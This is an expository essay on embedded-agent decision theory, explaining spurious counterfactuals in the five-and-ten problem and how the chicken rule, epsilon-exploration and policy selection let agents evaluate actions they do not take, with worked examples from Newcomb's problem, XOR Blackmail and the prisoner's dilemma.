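# Random exploration and the chicken rule as ways for an embedded agent to evaluate actions it will not take

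## Why an agent that can predict itself misjudges the actions it rejects

In decision theory, an embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about and can reason about itself. Textbook models mostly assume an agent that stands outside the world and asks how the world would respond to each of its options. That question is much harder for an embedded agent, because it may be able to predict its own choice, and then it has no sound way to work out what would happen if it chose differently. A claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take, is called an action counterfactual. Two related proposals try to make these claims trustworthy by keeping every action possible. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action at once. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes actions at random with some small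 total probability, epsilon. Agents without such rules can go badly wrong, which is the reason to consider them even though they look perverse.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function f from button presses to pixels. Because he sits outside the game, he can compute arg max f(a), the action a with the best output. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is not given such a function, and her decision is itself a fact about that world. She will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what a score for any other action would describe.

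The standard small example is the five-and-ten problem, for which Demski and Garrabrant cite a 2013 technical note by Benya Fallenstein. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10. Yet several respectable ways of reasoning can lead an agent with good self-knowledge to take the $5, no matter how long it thinks. This concerns Demski and Garrabrant because nobody can say in general what "the consequences of an action" are for an agent like Emmy, even when the agent only has to pick the larger of two sums. They do not expect future machines to fail at this particular choice.

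### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

A common way to score an action is by its conditional expectation: add "I take this action" to what the agent believes, and see how much utility it then expects. Philosophers call the theory that chooses this way evidential decision theory. Conditional probabilities are ratios, though, and if the agent is certain that it will not do A, the ratio breaks down for any consequence B:

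P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

So an agent that is sure it will take the $5 cannot calculate any value for taking the $10, not even a low one, and therefore cannot compare the two.

An agent can be certain of its own action even in simple settings. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will take exactly one action, so any sufficiently accurate description of the situation gives every other action probability zero. Under standard probability theory, an agent can reach this certainty without observing the world. The theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and the output of a known program is a logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code already knows what it will do. Real reasoners don't know every logical truth, but Demski and Garrabrant point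 out that a limited reasoner may still work out its own action before it acts.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives another example of the same failure, citing Spohn (1977). An agent choosing between $1 and $100 is certain that it will take the $1. Conditioning gives it no way to imagine taking the $100, so it takes the $1, which justifies its certainty.

### A proof that the $10 is worthless

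Proof-based decision theory avoids the division. The agent searches for proofs about what each action leads to, and chooses the action for which it can prove the highest utility. A sentence such as "if I take the 10, I get 10" is meaningful whether or not the agent takes the 10. But if the agent doesn't take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is also true, because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.

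Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, A and U. Each can refer to the other's source code, by a standard programming trick called quining. In slightly reworded form:

```
A():
    until time runs out, look for proofs of sentences like
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if any proof found has x > y:  return 5
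    otherwise:                     return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent receives whichever amount it picks, 5 or 10. Given enough time to search for proofs, it always picks 5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that 5 beats 10 and so pick 10 by default.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, as the agent's logic, and write □P for "PA proves P". If PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P:

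□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves, even though this conditional seems harmless. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove that 1 + 1 = 3, so it also does not prove "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3".

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
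2. The agent's search then turns up the proof. In P the value of x is 5 and the value of y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5, which makes "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" true.
4. The agent does not return 10, which makes "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" true as well. In classical logic an "if" sentence with a false first half is true no matter what the second half is.
5. So P is true. A proof of P would make P true.
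6. Everything up to here is elementary reasoning about two short programs, and PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while this agent has a time limit. A careful version needs a bounded form of the theorem, and a limit generous enough for the proof to fit.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, although it sounds circular, and PA has proved nothing false. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true simply because the agent never returns 10, and "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" is true for the same reason. The mistake is to treat one of these sentences as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the $10. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a false judgment that an action would go badly, which persists because it keeps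 the agent from taking the action. More reasoning does not remove this one, because the reasoning produces it. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not help either, because they deal with situations that could have come about, whereas this agent has to reason about a fixed program returning an output it does not return, which is logically impossible.

People can make a mild version of this mistake without harm. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might imagine taking the $5 and conclude "I'd have to be blind". That absurd prediction is about the worse option, so they still take the $10, whereas the formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better option.

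The agent's choice can depend on how the universe program is written. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, since finding a proof can only lead their agent to take the $5, and it takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two actions lead to and take whichever looks better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe as a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, an honest proof has to work through the added complexity, while a spurious proof can bypass it and stay about as short as before. On their account, the agent then finds the spurious proof first and takes the $5 again.

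*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects to step 2 on the grounds that the agent might not act on a proof of P even if one exists, because it might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop there. This objection fails against the program above, because a proof in favour of the $10 does not make that agent return anything, and any proof with x greater than y determines its choice, whenever it is found. The objection is stronger against the fairer agent. Applying Löb's argument to that agent requires showing that no rival proof comes earlier, and Demski and Garrabrant assert their claim about proof lengths without deriving it. The result is therefore firm for the lopsided agent but only plausible for the fair one. A reply to the post adds that the puzzle arises whatever the algorithm, since one still has to explain what the agent could be thinking in the case where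 it takes the $5.

### A false price that costs nothing

Perhaps the problem is that the agent demands proof. An agent that learned from experience and held its beliefs with some doubt might notice that $10 is more than $5. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-developed model of such a reasoner about mathematics, the logical inductor. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and improves them over time. Each statement is treated as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the algorithm's probability that day. Traders place orders based on the prices so far, while a slow process keeps publishing theorems. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while its possible losses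 stay limited. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought one share a day would risk a limited sum before the proof came out and make 50 cents a day from then on. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable logical inductors exist, though theirs is far too slow to use.

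A logical inductor can be unsure what a program will output, even when that program is the agent's own, so the division by zero need not arise. In 2017 Garrabrant showed that the $5 can win all the same. The agent faces the problem again and again, once for each n. Its utility is U = A/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. It asks the inductor for both conditional expectations and follows a simple rule:

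A = 5 if E(U | A = 5) > E(U | A = 10), and otherwise A = 10

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if a stated condition comes true, to hold E(U | A = 5) at about 0.5 and E(U | A = 10) at about 0. Because the first value is higher, the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about taking the 5, because they were accurate. Its bets about taking the 10 were badly wrong, but they are void because the agent did not take the 10, so the trader gets its stake back. It does the same thing in the next round, and the agent's choice converges to 5.

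The other traders have too little money to correct the price. Even a trader that correctly values the 10 at 1 cannot profit, because its bets on the 10 are void too. No trader makes unlimited gains, so the market still counts as a logical inductor. The guarantee that makes logical inductors good at learning does not constrain the value they assign to something that never happens.

Garrabrant proved that some logical inductor behaves like this, not that all do. Giving one trader most of the money is a worst case, chosen partly because the ordinary dynamics of these markets are very hard to analyse. The error is also easy to avoid in the toy problem. The payoff follows from the action by a one-line definition, so an inductor built to respect everything already proved, and its simple logical consequences, would value the 10 correctly. This fix doesn't work when the agent cannot prove what its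 actions lead to and has to learn it from cases, which is the situation logical inductors are for.

### Why a little uncertainty does not help

The usual reply is that no real agent is certain of its own action, because even an agent that knows its source code perfectly may not know the state of the hardware.

A spurious proof can still mislead an agent that is uncertain about its situation. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem, and note that the usual error can occur within that 95%. If the agent there values the 5 at $5 and, because of the spurious proof, the 10 at $0, the 5 gains a $4.75 advantage in expected value. The agent would then prefer the 10 only if, in the remaining 5% of cases, it valued the 10 at over $95 more than the 5.

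A little uncertainty about its own action lets an agent evaluate unlikely actions without dividing by zero, but it doesn't make those evaluations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and make it go right, but that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If this reasoning is why the agent goes left, something has gone wrong.

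Yudkowsky and Soares give a numerical example in which an agent again chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and an agent that learns a ray has hit it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 is then a sign of a ray, so the conditional expectation for the $100 is 100 − 1,000, a loss of $900, and the agent takes the $1. Its belief about the $100 is accurate, because it takes the $100 only when a ray hits it, and then it does lose $900. The same calculation would support the opposite habit if the agent had started with it. An agent that believed it almost always takes the $100 would value the $1 at a loss of $999 and take the $100, which would confirm its belief.

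Two years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had concluded from a similar example that conditioning, besides sometimes being undefined, can mislead when it is defined. Conditioning on an unusual action brings in whatever would have caused the agent to take it, and that cause may have nothing to do with the action's merits. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that agents should stop using conditional expectations as counterfactuals. The chicken rule and epsilon-exploration are more conservative because they keep the agent's way of evaluating actions and instead change when it takes them.

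Garrabrant's rich trader shows why the agent's behaviour has to change. Even if someone adjusted the market to always give the 10 at least a small probability, the trader would lose nothing, because its false bets are settled only on days when the agent takes the 10. An agent that learns therefore has to take each action sometimes, and for a better reason than a hardware fault. If an agent reasons by proof, PA must not be able to prove beforehand that the agent won't take an action, because then every claim about where that action leads, good or bad, would be vacuously true.

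## How the chicken rule and random exploration keep every action possible

Vladimir Nesov arrived at the chicken rule in April 2011 and put it this way: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Later that year Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built an agent around it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand.) With PA as the agent's logic, the algorithm is short:

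```
A():
    1. if PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:  return a
    2. for each action a, find a number u such that
           PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
       (if some action has no such u, give up)
    3. return the action with the highest u
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev called it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. It uses the oracle only to learn whether PA proves a given sentence, so its search has no time limit, and a "no" means that no proof exists.

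Slepnev's argument was about a different puzzle, but it also applies to the five-and-ten problem. PA can prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the universe's code alone. Suppose PA also proved the spurious "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". It would then prove that A() is not 10, since the two sentences together imply this. Step 1 would then make the agent take the 10, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it does not prove the spurious sentence. The agent finds one value for each action, 5 and 10, and takes the 10.

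The earlier argument from Löb's theorem fails for this agent because a proof of the spurious sentence would make that sentence false, whereas the argument requires such a proof to make it true.

The same reasoning shows that the rule never fires, though the agent still benefits from having it. Step 1 returns an action only when PA has proved that the agent does not return it, and because PA is sound, it never proves this about an action the agent does return.

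The agent still needs some picture of taking the $5, and it gets one from worlds in which the chicken rule fired. This is because PA has many models, which are structures in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and since PA represents proofs as numbers, such a model can contain a "proof" that nobody could write down. Because PA does not prove that the agent refuses the $5, there is some model in which the agent takes it. The real proofs about both bills exist in that model too, so steps 2 and 3 would lead the agent to the $10. It can only have taken the $5 through step 1, which means that the model contains a "proof" that it does not take the $5. Judging the $5 this way does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, where the payoff is the same whatever made the agent act, but it can do harm where the payoff depends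 on whether the rule fired.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether a less perverse rule would do. The agents in that paper have no step 1. For each action, they test possible utilities in a fixed order that they know, and keep the first one that PA proves. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10 bill, it also proves every claim about what happens if it does, so the agent keeps whichever utility it tests first. Suppose it tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. A proof that it won't take the 10 would then lead it to take the 5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that it won't take the 10, and the agent takes the 5. Now suppose it tests infinity first for every action. A proof that it won't take the 10 would make the 10 look infinitely good, so the agent would take it and the proof would be wrong, just as with the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen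 proved that testing infinity first, or at least the highest possible utility, is the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

The result covers only this simple class of agents, which know everything that PA proves. Benson-Tilsen called it "small evidence" that such agents may have to cripple their own self-knowledge, but still found the strategy unappealing.

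### From proof to probability

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested another source of alternatives, which was to give the agent a very low probability of acting at random. The reply was that others had already discussed this, and that copies of the agent would have to randomise together for it to work. Random action and the chicken rule look like separate ideas, but Demski's post *Troll Bridge* connects them through a chain of four rules:

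- **A.** If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
- **B.** If your probability of taking an action is 0, take it.
- **C.** If your probability of taking an action is below epsilon, take it.
- **D.** Take the action at random with probability epsilon.

Nesov's Rule A keeps claims about an action from being vacuously true. Rule B serves the same purpose for an agent that reasons with probabilities, by preventing the division by zero. If the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences its logic refutes, A and B are the same rule.

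Rule C deals with estimates that are defined but poor. An agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes, and, as the forum post *Musings on Exploration* points out, dividing by a small P(A) to calculate P(B | A) magnifies any error in P(B and A). An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 if the agent takes the action half the time, but 0.5 if it takes the action once in 500 rounds. Under rule C the agent keeps taking every action, so its estimates rest on experience. Rule D also achieves this, but its randomness comes from an outside source, such as a coin, rather than from the agent's own probabilities.

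The important difference in this sequence of rules is between B and C. An agent with sound logic never has to act on rules A or B, so it loses nothing by having them. Rules C and D protect the agent only because it actually takes actions that it thinks are bad.

### Two agents that explore unpredictably

Researchers have built rule C into agents that use a logical inductor. Write Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, Aₙ for the agent's action that day and Uₙ for its utility. The agent decides whether to explore by means of a sentence that refers to its own price:

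Sₙ ↔ Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε

So Sₙ is true exactly when the market prices it below epsilon, and the agent explores on the days when Sₙ is true.

Suppose epsilon is 0.02. If the price stayed at 1 cent, Sₙ would be true every day, and a trader could keep buying shares for 1 cent that pay a dollar. If the price stayed at 3 cents, Sₙ would be false every day, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 3 cents. A logical inductor allows neither, so the price settles at 2 cents, slightly below on some days and slightly above on others. Sₙ must also be true on about 2% of days, or a trader could profit by always buying or always selling at 2 cents. No efficient trader can predict which days those will be, because it could otherwise make unlimited profit.

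On an exploration day, the agent takes whichever action it least expects to take, given that it is exploring. An action taken less often than the others on these days would soon become the least expected, so the agent would take it. In the long run, each action therefore gets at least an equal share of the exploration days, which is ε/|A| of all days, where |A| is the number of actions.

On all other days the agent takes the action that it ranks highest, and there are two versions of the ranking:

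- LIEDT (logical-induction evidential decision theory) ranks an action a by E(Uₙ | Aₙ = a), the utility it expects given that it takes a.
- LICDT (the causal version) ranks it by E(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ), the utility it expects given that it takes a while exploring.

LICDT treats exploration as a randomised trial. Whatever usually prompts the agent to take an action might also affect the outcome, so LICDT uses only the days when the agent took the action unpredictably, which is meant to remove that influence.

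If utility depends only on the action, and no two actions have the same utility, both agents learn to take the best action every day they don't explore. Exploration guarantees that the agent keeps taking each action, so the inductor's estimate of each action's utility becomes arbitrarily accurate. Once the errors are smaller than half the gap between the best action and the second best, the agent ranks the best one first. The rich trader that held the value of the $10 at zero can still do so for a while, but it now loses money each time the agent explores and takes the $10, and it eventually runs out of money.

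This works only if the agent cannot foresee its own exploration. Suppose it instead explored every hundredth day, on a schedule it knew. The rich trader could then bet that the 10 is worthless on all the other days, when the agent never takes it, and lose nothing. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of both logic and learning. In logical terms, an agent that knows it is not about to explore may again be certain of its action, which brings back the original problem. In learning terms, the agent could treat its exploration days as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days, even though exploration may be its only source of data about some actions.

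In the five-and-ten problem the price of all this is low. With epsilon at 0.02 and two actions, the agent explores into the $5 on 1% of days and takes the $10 on the other 99%, partly by choice and partly by exploration. Its average payoff is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95

An agent that explores at random gives up 5 cents a day to avoid getting stuck taking the $5 bill, but it keeps losing that money long after it has learned which bill is worth more.

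### Exploring less and less

An agent can lose less to exploration by exploring less often as it learns. *Density Zero Exploration*, a post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, works out how fast the exploration rate may fall. The probability of exploring must approach zero, so that the agent gives up almost nothing in the long run. But the probabilities must also add up to infinity, so that a trader who keeps betting against a good action loses without limit.

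An exploration rate of 1/2ⁿ on day n falls too fast. The probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can expect to explore only about once ever, and a rich enough trader can absorb the loss. A rate of 1/n also falls to zero, but its sum grows without bound. A trader can still beat it by betting only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the rate on the k-th of those days is 1/2ᵏ and the sum is finite again. If those are the days that matter most, the agent goes wrong on all of them.

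The remedy is to guarantee unlimited exploration on every infinite set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. Give each such set X a weight p(X) above zero, with all the weights adding up to 1, and explore with probability at least p(X)/k on the k-th day in X. For any one set these probabilities still add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The total probability of exploring on day n is

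Σ p(X) · Xₙ

where the sum runs over all the sets, and Xₙ is 1/k if n is the k-th day in X and 0 if n is not in X. This total approaches zero. On such a schedule, the agent's average payoff in the five-and-ten problem climbs towards the full $10.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A falling exploration rate helps only if mistakes are temporary. Suppose one action permanently destroys everything of value, and the agent randomly takes it in 1% of rounds. The chance of avoiding that action for 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The agent will probably have taken it by round 69.

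If exploration slows too gradually, it only delays the fatal action. If the agent tries that action with probability 1/n on round n, starting with round 2, its chance of surviving through round N is exactly 1/N, which is 1 in 500 after 500 rounds and approaches zero. If the probability is instead 1/2ⁿ, starting with round 1, the agent has about a 29% chance of never trying the action, but a rich trader can outlast this schedule. With independent trials, an agent has some chance of avoiding an action forever only if the probabilities of trying it have a finite sum, and a finite sum also lets a false belief survive. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it.

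*Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemic, makes this its main objection to exploration steps. It gives launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as examples of actions an agent should not try at random. The post argues that an agent should explore only when it believes that the action is not a trap and that what it learns will improve later choices enough to outweigh any loss from the trial. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, already works this way. It considers every computable environment, weights simpler ones more heavily, and maximises its total expected reward, so it gathers information when doing so raises that total. LIEDT and LICDT, as they stand, cannot reason this way because they score each round separately, so they cannot represent a lasting loss or the later benefit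 of something learned.

This explains well why a sensible agent tries things, but it doesn't replace forced exploration in the case that motivated forced exploration. An agent already convinced that the $10 is worthless or ruinous sees no value in checking. *Musings* concedes that AIXI has this weakness, citing work by Jan Leike and Hutter. If AIXI's starting assumptions give high probability to a world where any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell, AIXI follows that sequence forever.

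The post proposes that the agent defer to a human whenever it suspects a trap. Under one such scheme, the number of deferrals over n rounds grows only as n^(2/3), so the share of decisions it defers approaches zero. Later on, the agent can look for evidence elsewhere. For example, it can learn a good deal about large nuclear tests from small ones, and a danger at a particle accelerator's highest energies should leave traces at lower ones. A hypothesis that adds a special law of nature triggered by only one action is also more complicated, so it starts with less weight.

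Commenters on the post doubted that traps always give such warning. One described a universe that can escape heat death only through a controlled collapse of the vacuum, where the experiments needed to make this safe might set off an uncontrolled collapse. This commenter argued that no design could be almost certain of handling every trap, and that the realistic aim is an agent that makes the best choice given its beliefs. Even that is hard to compute, which is one reason practical algorithms explore in simpler ways.

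Another commenter argued that a logical inductor learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. An agent facing a choice only once could then learn from others' mistakes, and only a few agents would ruin themselves by exploring. The reply was that the standard agents still explore infinitely often, however much they learn from others. Both points seem right. Learning from simpler agents reduces how much an agent needs to explore, but an agent with a fixed exploration rule won't explore any less.

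### Whether an agent would keep its exploration step

An agent that can rewrite itself might delete the chicken rule, a possibility Benson-Tilsen raised in 2014 and left open. *Musings* predicts that any agent with an exploration step would remove that step as it matured, because of the risk of catastrophe. The post notes that, by AIXI's own beliefs, its ordinary policy has higher expected utility than the same policy with exploration added.

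A commenter was not convinced, arguing that an agent would keep exploration if it was useful and the agent could recognise this. The case is clearest for the chicken rule, since the agent can see that without the rule it would lose its ability to reason about the actions it rejects, and that the rule does no harm if its logic is sound. The way the agent would respond to a proof that it will not take an action protects its reasoning when it finds no such proof. The commenter thought the same considerations seemed to apply to exploration, but warned that the parallel might break down. Löb's theorem shapes what is known about self-trust in agents that reason by proof, and it does not hold if "provable" is replaced with "has probability at least 0.95".

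The defence seems weaker for real exploration. An agent that trusts its current estimates expects exploration to bring a steady loss, 5 cents a day in the five-and-ten problem, and no benefit. Exploration would correct the estimates if they were wrong, but the agent can see this benefit only if it doubts them.

More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched proofs that, under certain conditions, agents following updateless decision theory do not prefer to modify themselves, but this does not settle whether an agent would keep an exploration step. The agents in these proofs always take the action with the highest expected utility and have no exploration step. The most developed theorem requires the agent to be certain that it acts this way, and an agent that explores 2% of the time cannot be. The theorems also assume that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour,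 which makes an agent indifferent between two designs that act alike. Deleting an exploration step changes how the agent acts, so this assumption gives it no reason to keep the step.

The paper also assumes that the agent does not already know what it will do, so that its conditional expectations make sense. The chicken rule is meant to ensure this. Demski and colleagues add that a learning agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time. An agent that deletes its exploration step has even more difficulty, because it stops trying the actions that could reveal the mistake.

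## Why random trials mislead an agent that others can predict

When an agent explores, it learns what happens if it takes an action unexpectedly. The result can be very different when it takes the same action habitually, because others may respond to what they expect it to do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft may be profitable, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing is profitable and became a thief, the interviewer would not hire it.

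In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant traces the problem to the exploration rule. An agent with such a rule can take an action either because it ranks that action highest or because the rule selects it at random. Others may be able to predict the first kind of choice but not the second. This matters whenever the environment contains a predictor, meaning any part whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's action.

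### A predictor that knows only what the agent knows

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. One always holds a small sum. The other holds a large sum only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone ("one-boxing") rather than both ("two-boxing").

LIEDT, the logical-induction agent that ranks actions by their conditional expectations, learns to two-box if the predictor knows no more than it does. Suppose the predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor and fills the large box in proportion to the probability of one-boxing. The utility on day n is then

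Uₙ = 10 · Pₙ(one-box) − 1 if the agent one-boxes
Uₙ = 10 · Pₙ(one-box) if it two-boxes

where the 1 is the small sum that a one-boxer gives up. The proof is short:

1. Because of exploration, both conditional expectations become accurate.
2. Pₙ(one-box) is a price in the agent's own market. The inductor can look it up, so conditioning on either action leaves it unchanged. Call it p.
3. The expectation given one-boxing therefore approaches 10p − 1, and the expectation given two-boxing approaches 10p.
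4. Two-boxing looks better by 1 whatever p is, so in the long run the agent two-boxes on every day it does not explore.

With epsilon at 0.02, the agent takes its less favoured action on 1% of days. The payoffs are:

| The agent's habit | p | Payoff when it one-boxes | Payoff when it two-boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Two-boxing | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

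Exploration compares the two payoffs within a row, and two-boxing yields 1 more in both rows. The agent's loss comes from the drop between the first row and the second. No single trial can show that drop, because one surprising choice does not change p. LICDT makes the same mistake because it counts only the days when it explored.

The result changes if the predictor is perfect. It then foresees the random trials too, so the payoff is 9 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and both agents learn to one-box. A habitual one-boxer still averages 8.91, as before, but the agent can discover the value of one-boxing by exploring only if the predictor is perfect.

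The predictor can even be weaker than the agent, as in the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. The agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction, while the predictor can learn the agent's habits but cannot foresee its rare trials. If the large box can hold $1,000,000 and the small one holds $1,000, the agent finds that two-boxing always brings $1,000 more, so it settles on two-boxing and ends up with $1,000 a round.

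The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Garrabrant considers a LIEDT agent whose opponent is about equally powerful and tries to imitate it. If both start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's random defections, so they earn the agent 2 instead of 1, and it learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and defects as well. The agent sees that its opponent has stopped cooperating, but its trials give it no reason to connect that with its own choices.

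### A predictor that knows more than the agent

A problem called XOR Blackmail shows how a well-informed predictor can mislead LICDT. Each round, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. A researcher who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response may send a letter asking for a payment of 1. The researcher sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster is happening, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter.

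Paying does nothing to prevent the disaster, but LICDT learns to pay because of what happens on days when it receives a letter and explores. If exploration makes it pay, it loses 1 and there is never a disaster, because the researcher would not have sent the letter otherwise. If exploration makes it refuse, there is always a disaster, and it loses 2.

An agent that always pays gets a letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster, while one that always refuses gets a letter only when there is a disaster. Leaving exploration aside, their average payoffs are:

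Always pay: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01
Always refuse: 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02

LICDT chooses its action at random on exploration days. But it learns what to do about letters only from days with a letter, and the researcher picked those days knowing how each trial would turn out. That selection creates the link between refusing and disaster. An agent that trusts its trials completely will treat any prediction of them as an effect of its action. This gives the right answer against a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem but the wrong answer here.

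Demski later found that an agent using the epsilon version of the chicken rule may refuse the blackmailer after all, provided the disaster is much rarer than exploration. Suppose epsilon is 0.02 and the disaster occurs once in 10,000 rounds. If the agent paid in 2% of all rounds, about 99.5% of its letters would come in rounds when it pays. It would learn this, so on receiving a letter it would be 99.5% sure that it was about to pay. Refusing would then have a probability below epsilon, so the rule would make it refuse. It must therefore pay in fewer than 2% of rounds, and in most rounds the researcher foresees a refusal and sends nothing. The agent avoids most of the cost of blackmail, but it refuses because it is too confident that it will pay, which Demski called "an absolutely terrible reason".

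The same rule hurts the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees whether the large box is full before it chooses. A perfect predictor fills the box only if the agent will respond to a full box by one-boxing. If the agent kept seeing full boxes, it would become almost certain that it one-boxes when the box is full. The rule would then make it two-box, so the predictor would leave the box empty. Demski concluded that this agent sees a full box only finitely many times, and after that sees only empty ones.

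### Trials that others can see coming

One remedy is for the agent to explore according to a pseudorandom sequence that others can easily predict. It would then see how the world responds to an action it takes reliably. Demski examined this idea in *Predictable Exploration* (2017) and found that if the agent can also predict the sequence, its conditional expectations for the other actions are again undefined or unreliable, but if nobody can predict the sequence, the agent learns only what happens when its actions are surprising.

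Predictable trials of single actions would also fail in the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent that sees the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent would learn never to cooperate. Demski therefore suggested exploring over policies, which are rules for responding to what the agent observes or believes. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the other player's cooperation. With the payoffs above, a player who raises their chance of cooperating by one percentage point loses 0.01 in expected payoff but gains 0.02 from NicerBot's matching increase, so cooperating is the better choice. Two NicerBots each try to be slightly more cooperative than the other, which pushes both towards full cooperation. An agent that tried out NicerBot where such opponents could see it would do well and could adopt the policy permanently.

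Demski saw problems with this plan. LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot because their random defections do not affect its forecast and so appear to have no downside. A shrewder opponent might also deliberately keep defecting against NicerBot until the agent tried a more generous policy. Even two NicerBots are not quite in equilibrium, since either one could cooperate slightly less and still receive almost full cooperation.

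A commenter described choosing a policy as choosing which connections to keep between the agent's action and whatever predicts it. The chicken rule and random exploration break all of them. This helps in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. It hurts in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent's partner needs to know what the agent will do. An agent that chooses among policies could in principle be unpredictable in the first game and predictable in the second, but it still has to learn what each policy would lead to.

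### Letting an earlier stage choose the policy

To escape the dilemma, the trials must be unpredictable to whatever chooses the policy but predictable to everyone else. An early stage of a logical inductor meets this condition, because it cannot foresee trials that a longer-running inductor can. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned this into a decision procedure. On day n the agent goes back to the market as it stood on a much earlier day f(n), such as log n, and proceeds as follows:

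1. It uses the early market to estimate the expected utility of each policy.
2. It picks the best policy, or occasionally a random one, using trials that the early market cannot predict.
3. It gives the chosen policy the beliefs of the full market Pₙ, and the policy returns an action.

With the natural logarithm, the agent would use the market of about day 14 to choose its policy for day one million. That policy can still use everything the agent has learned since then.

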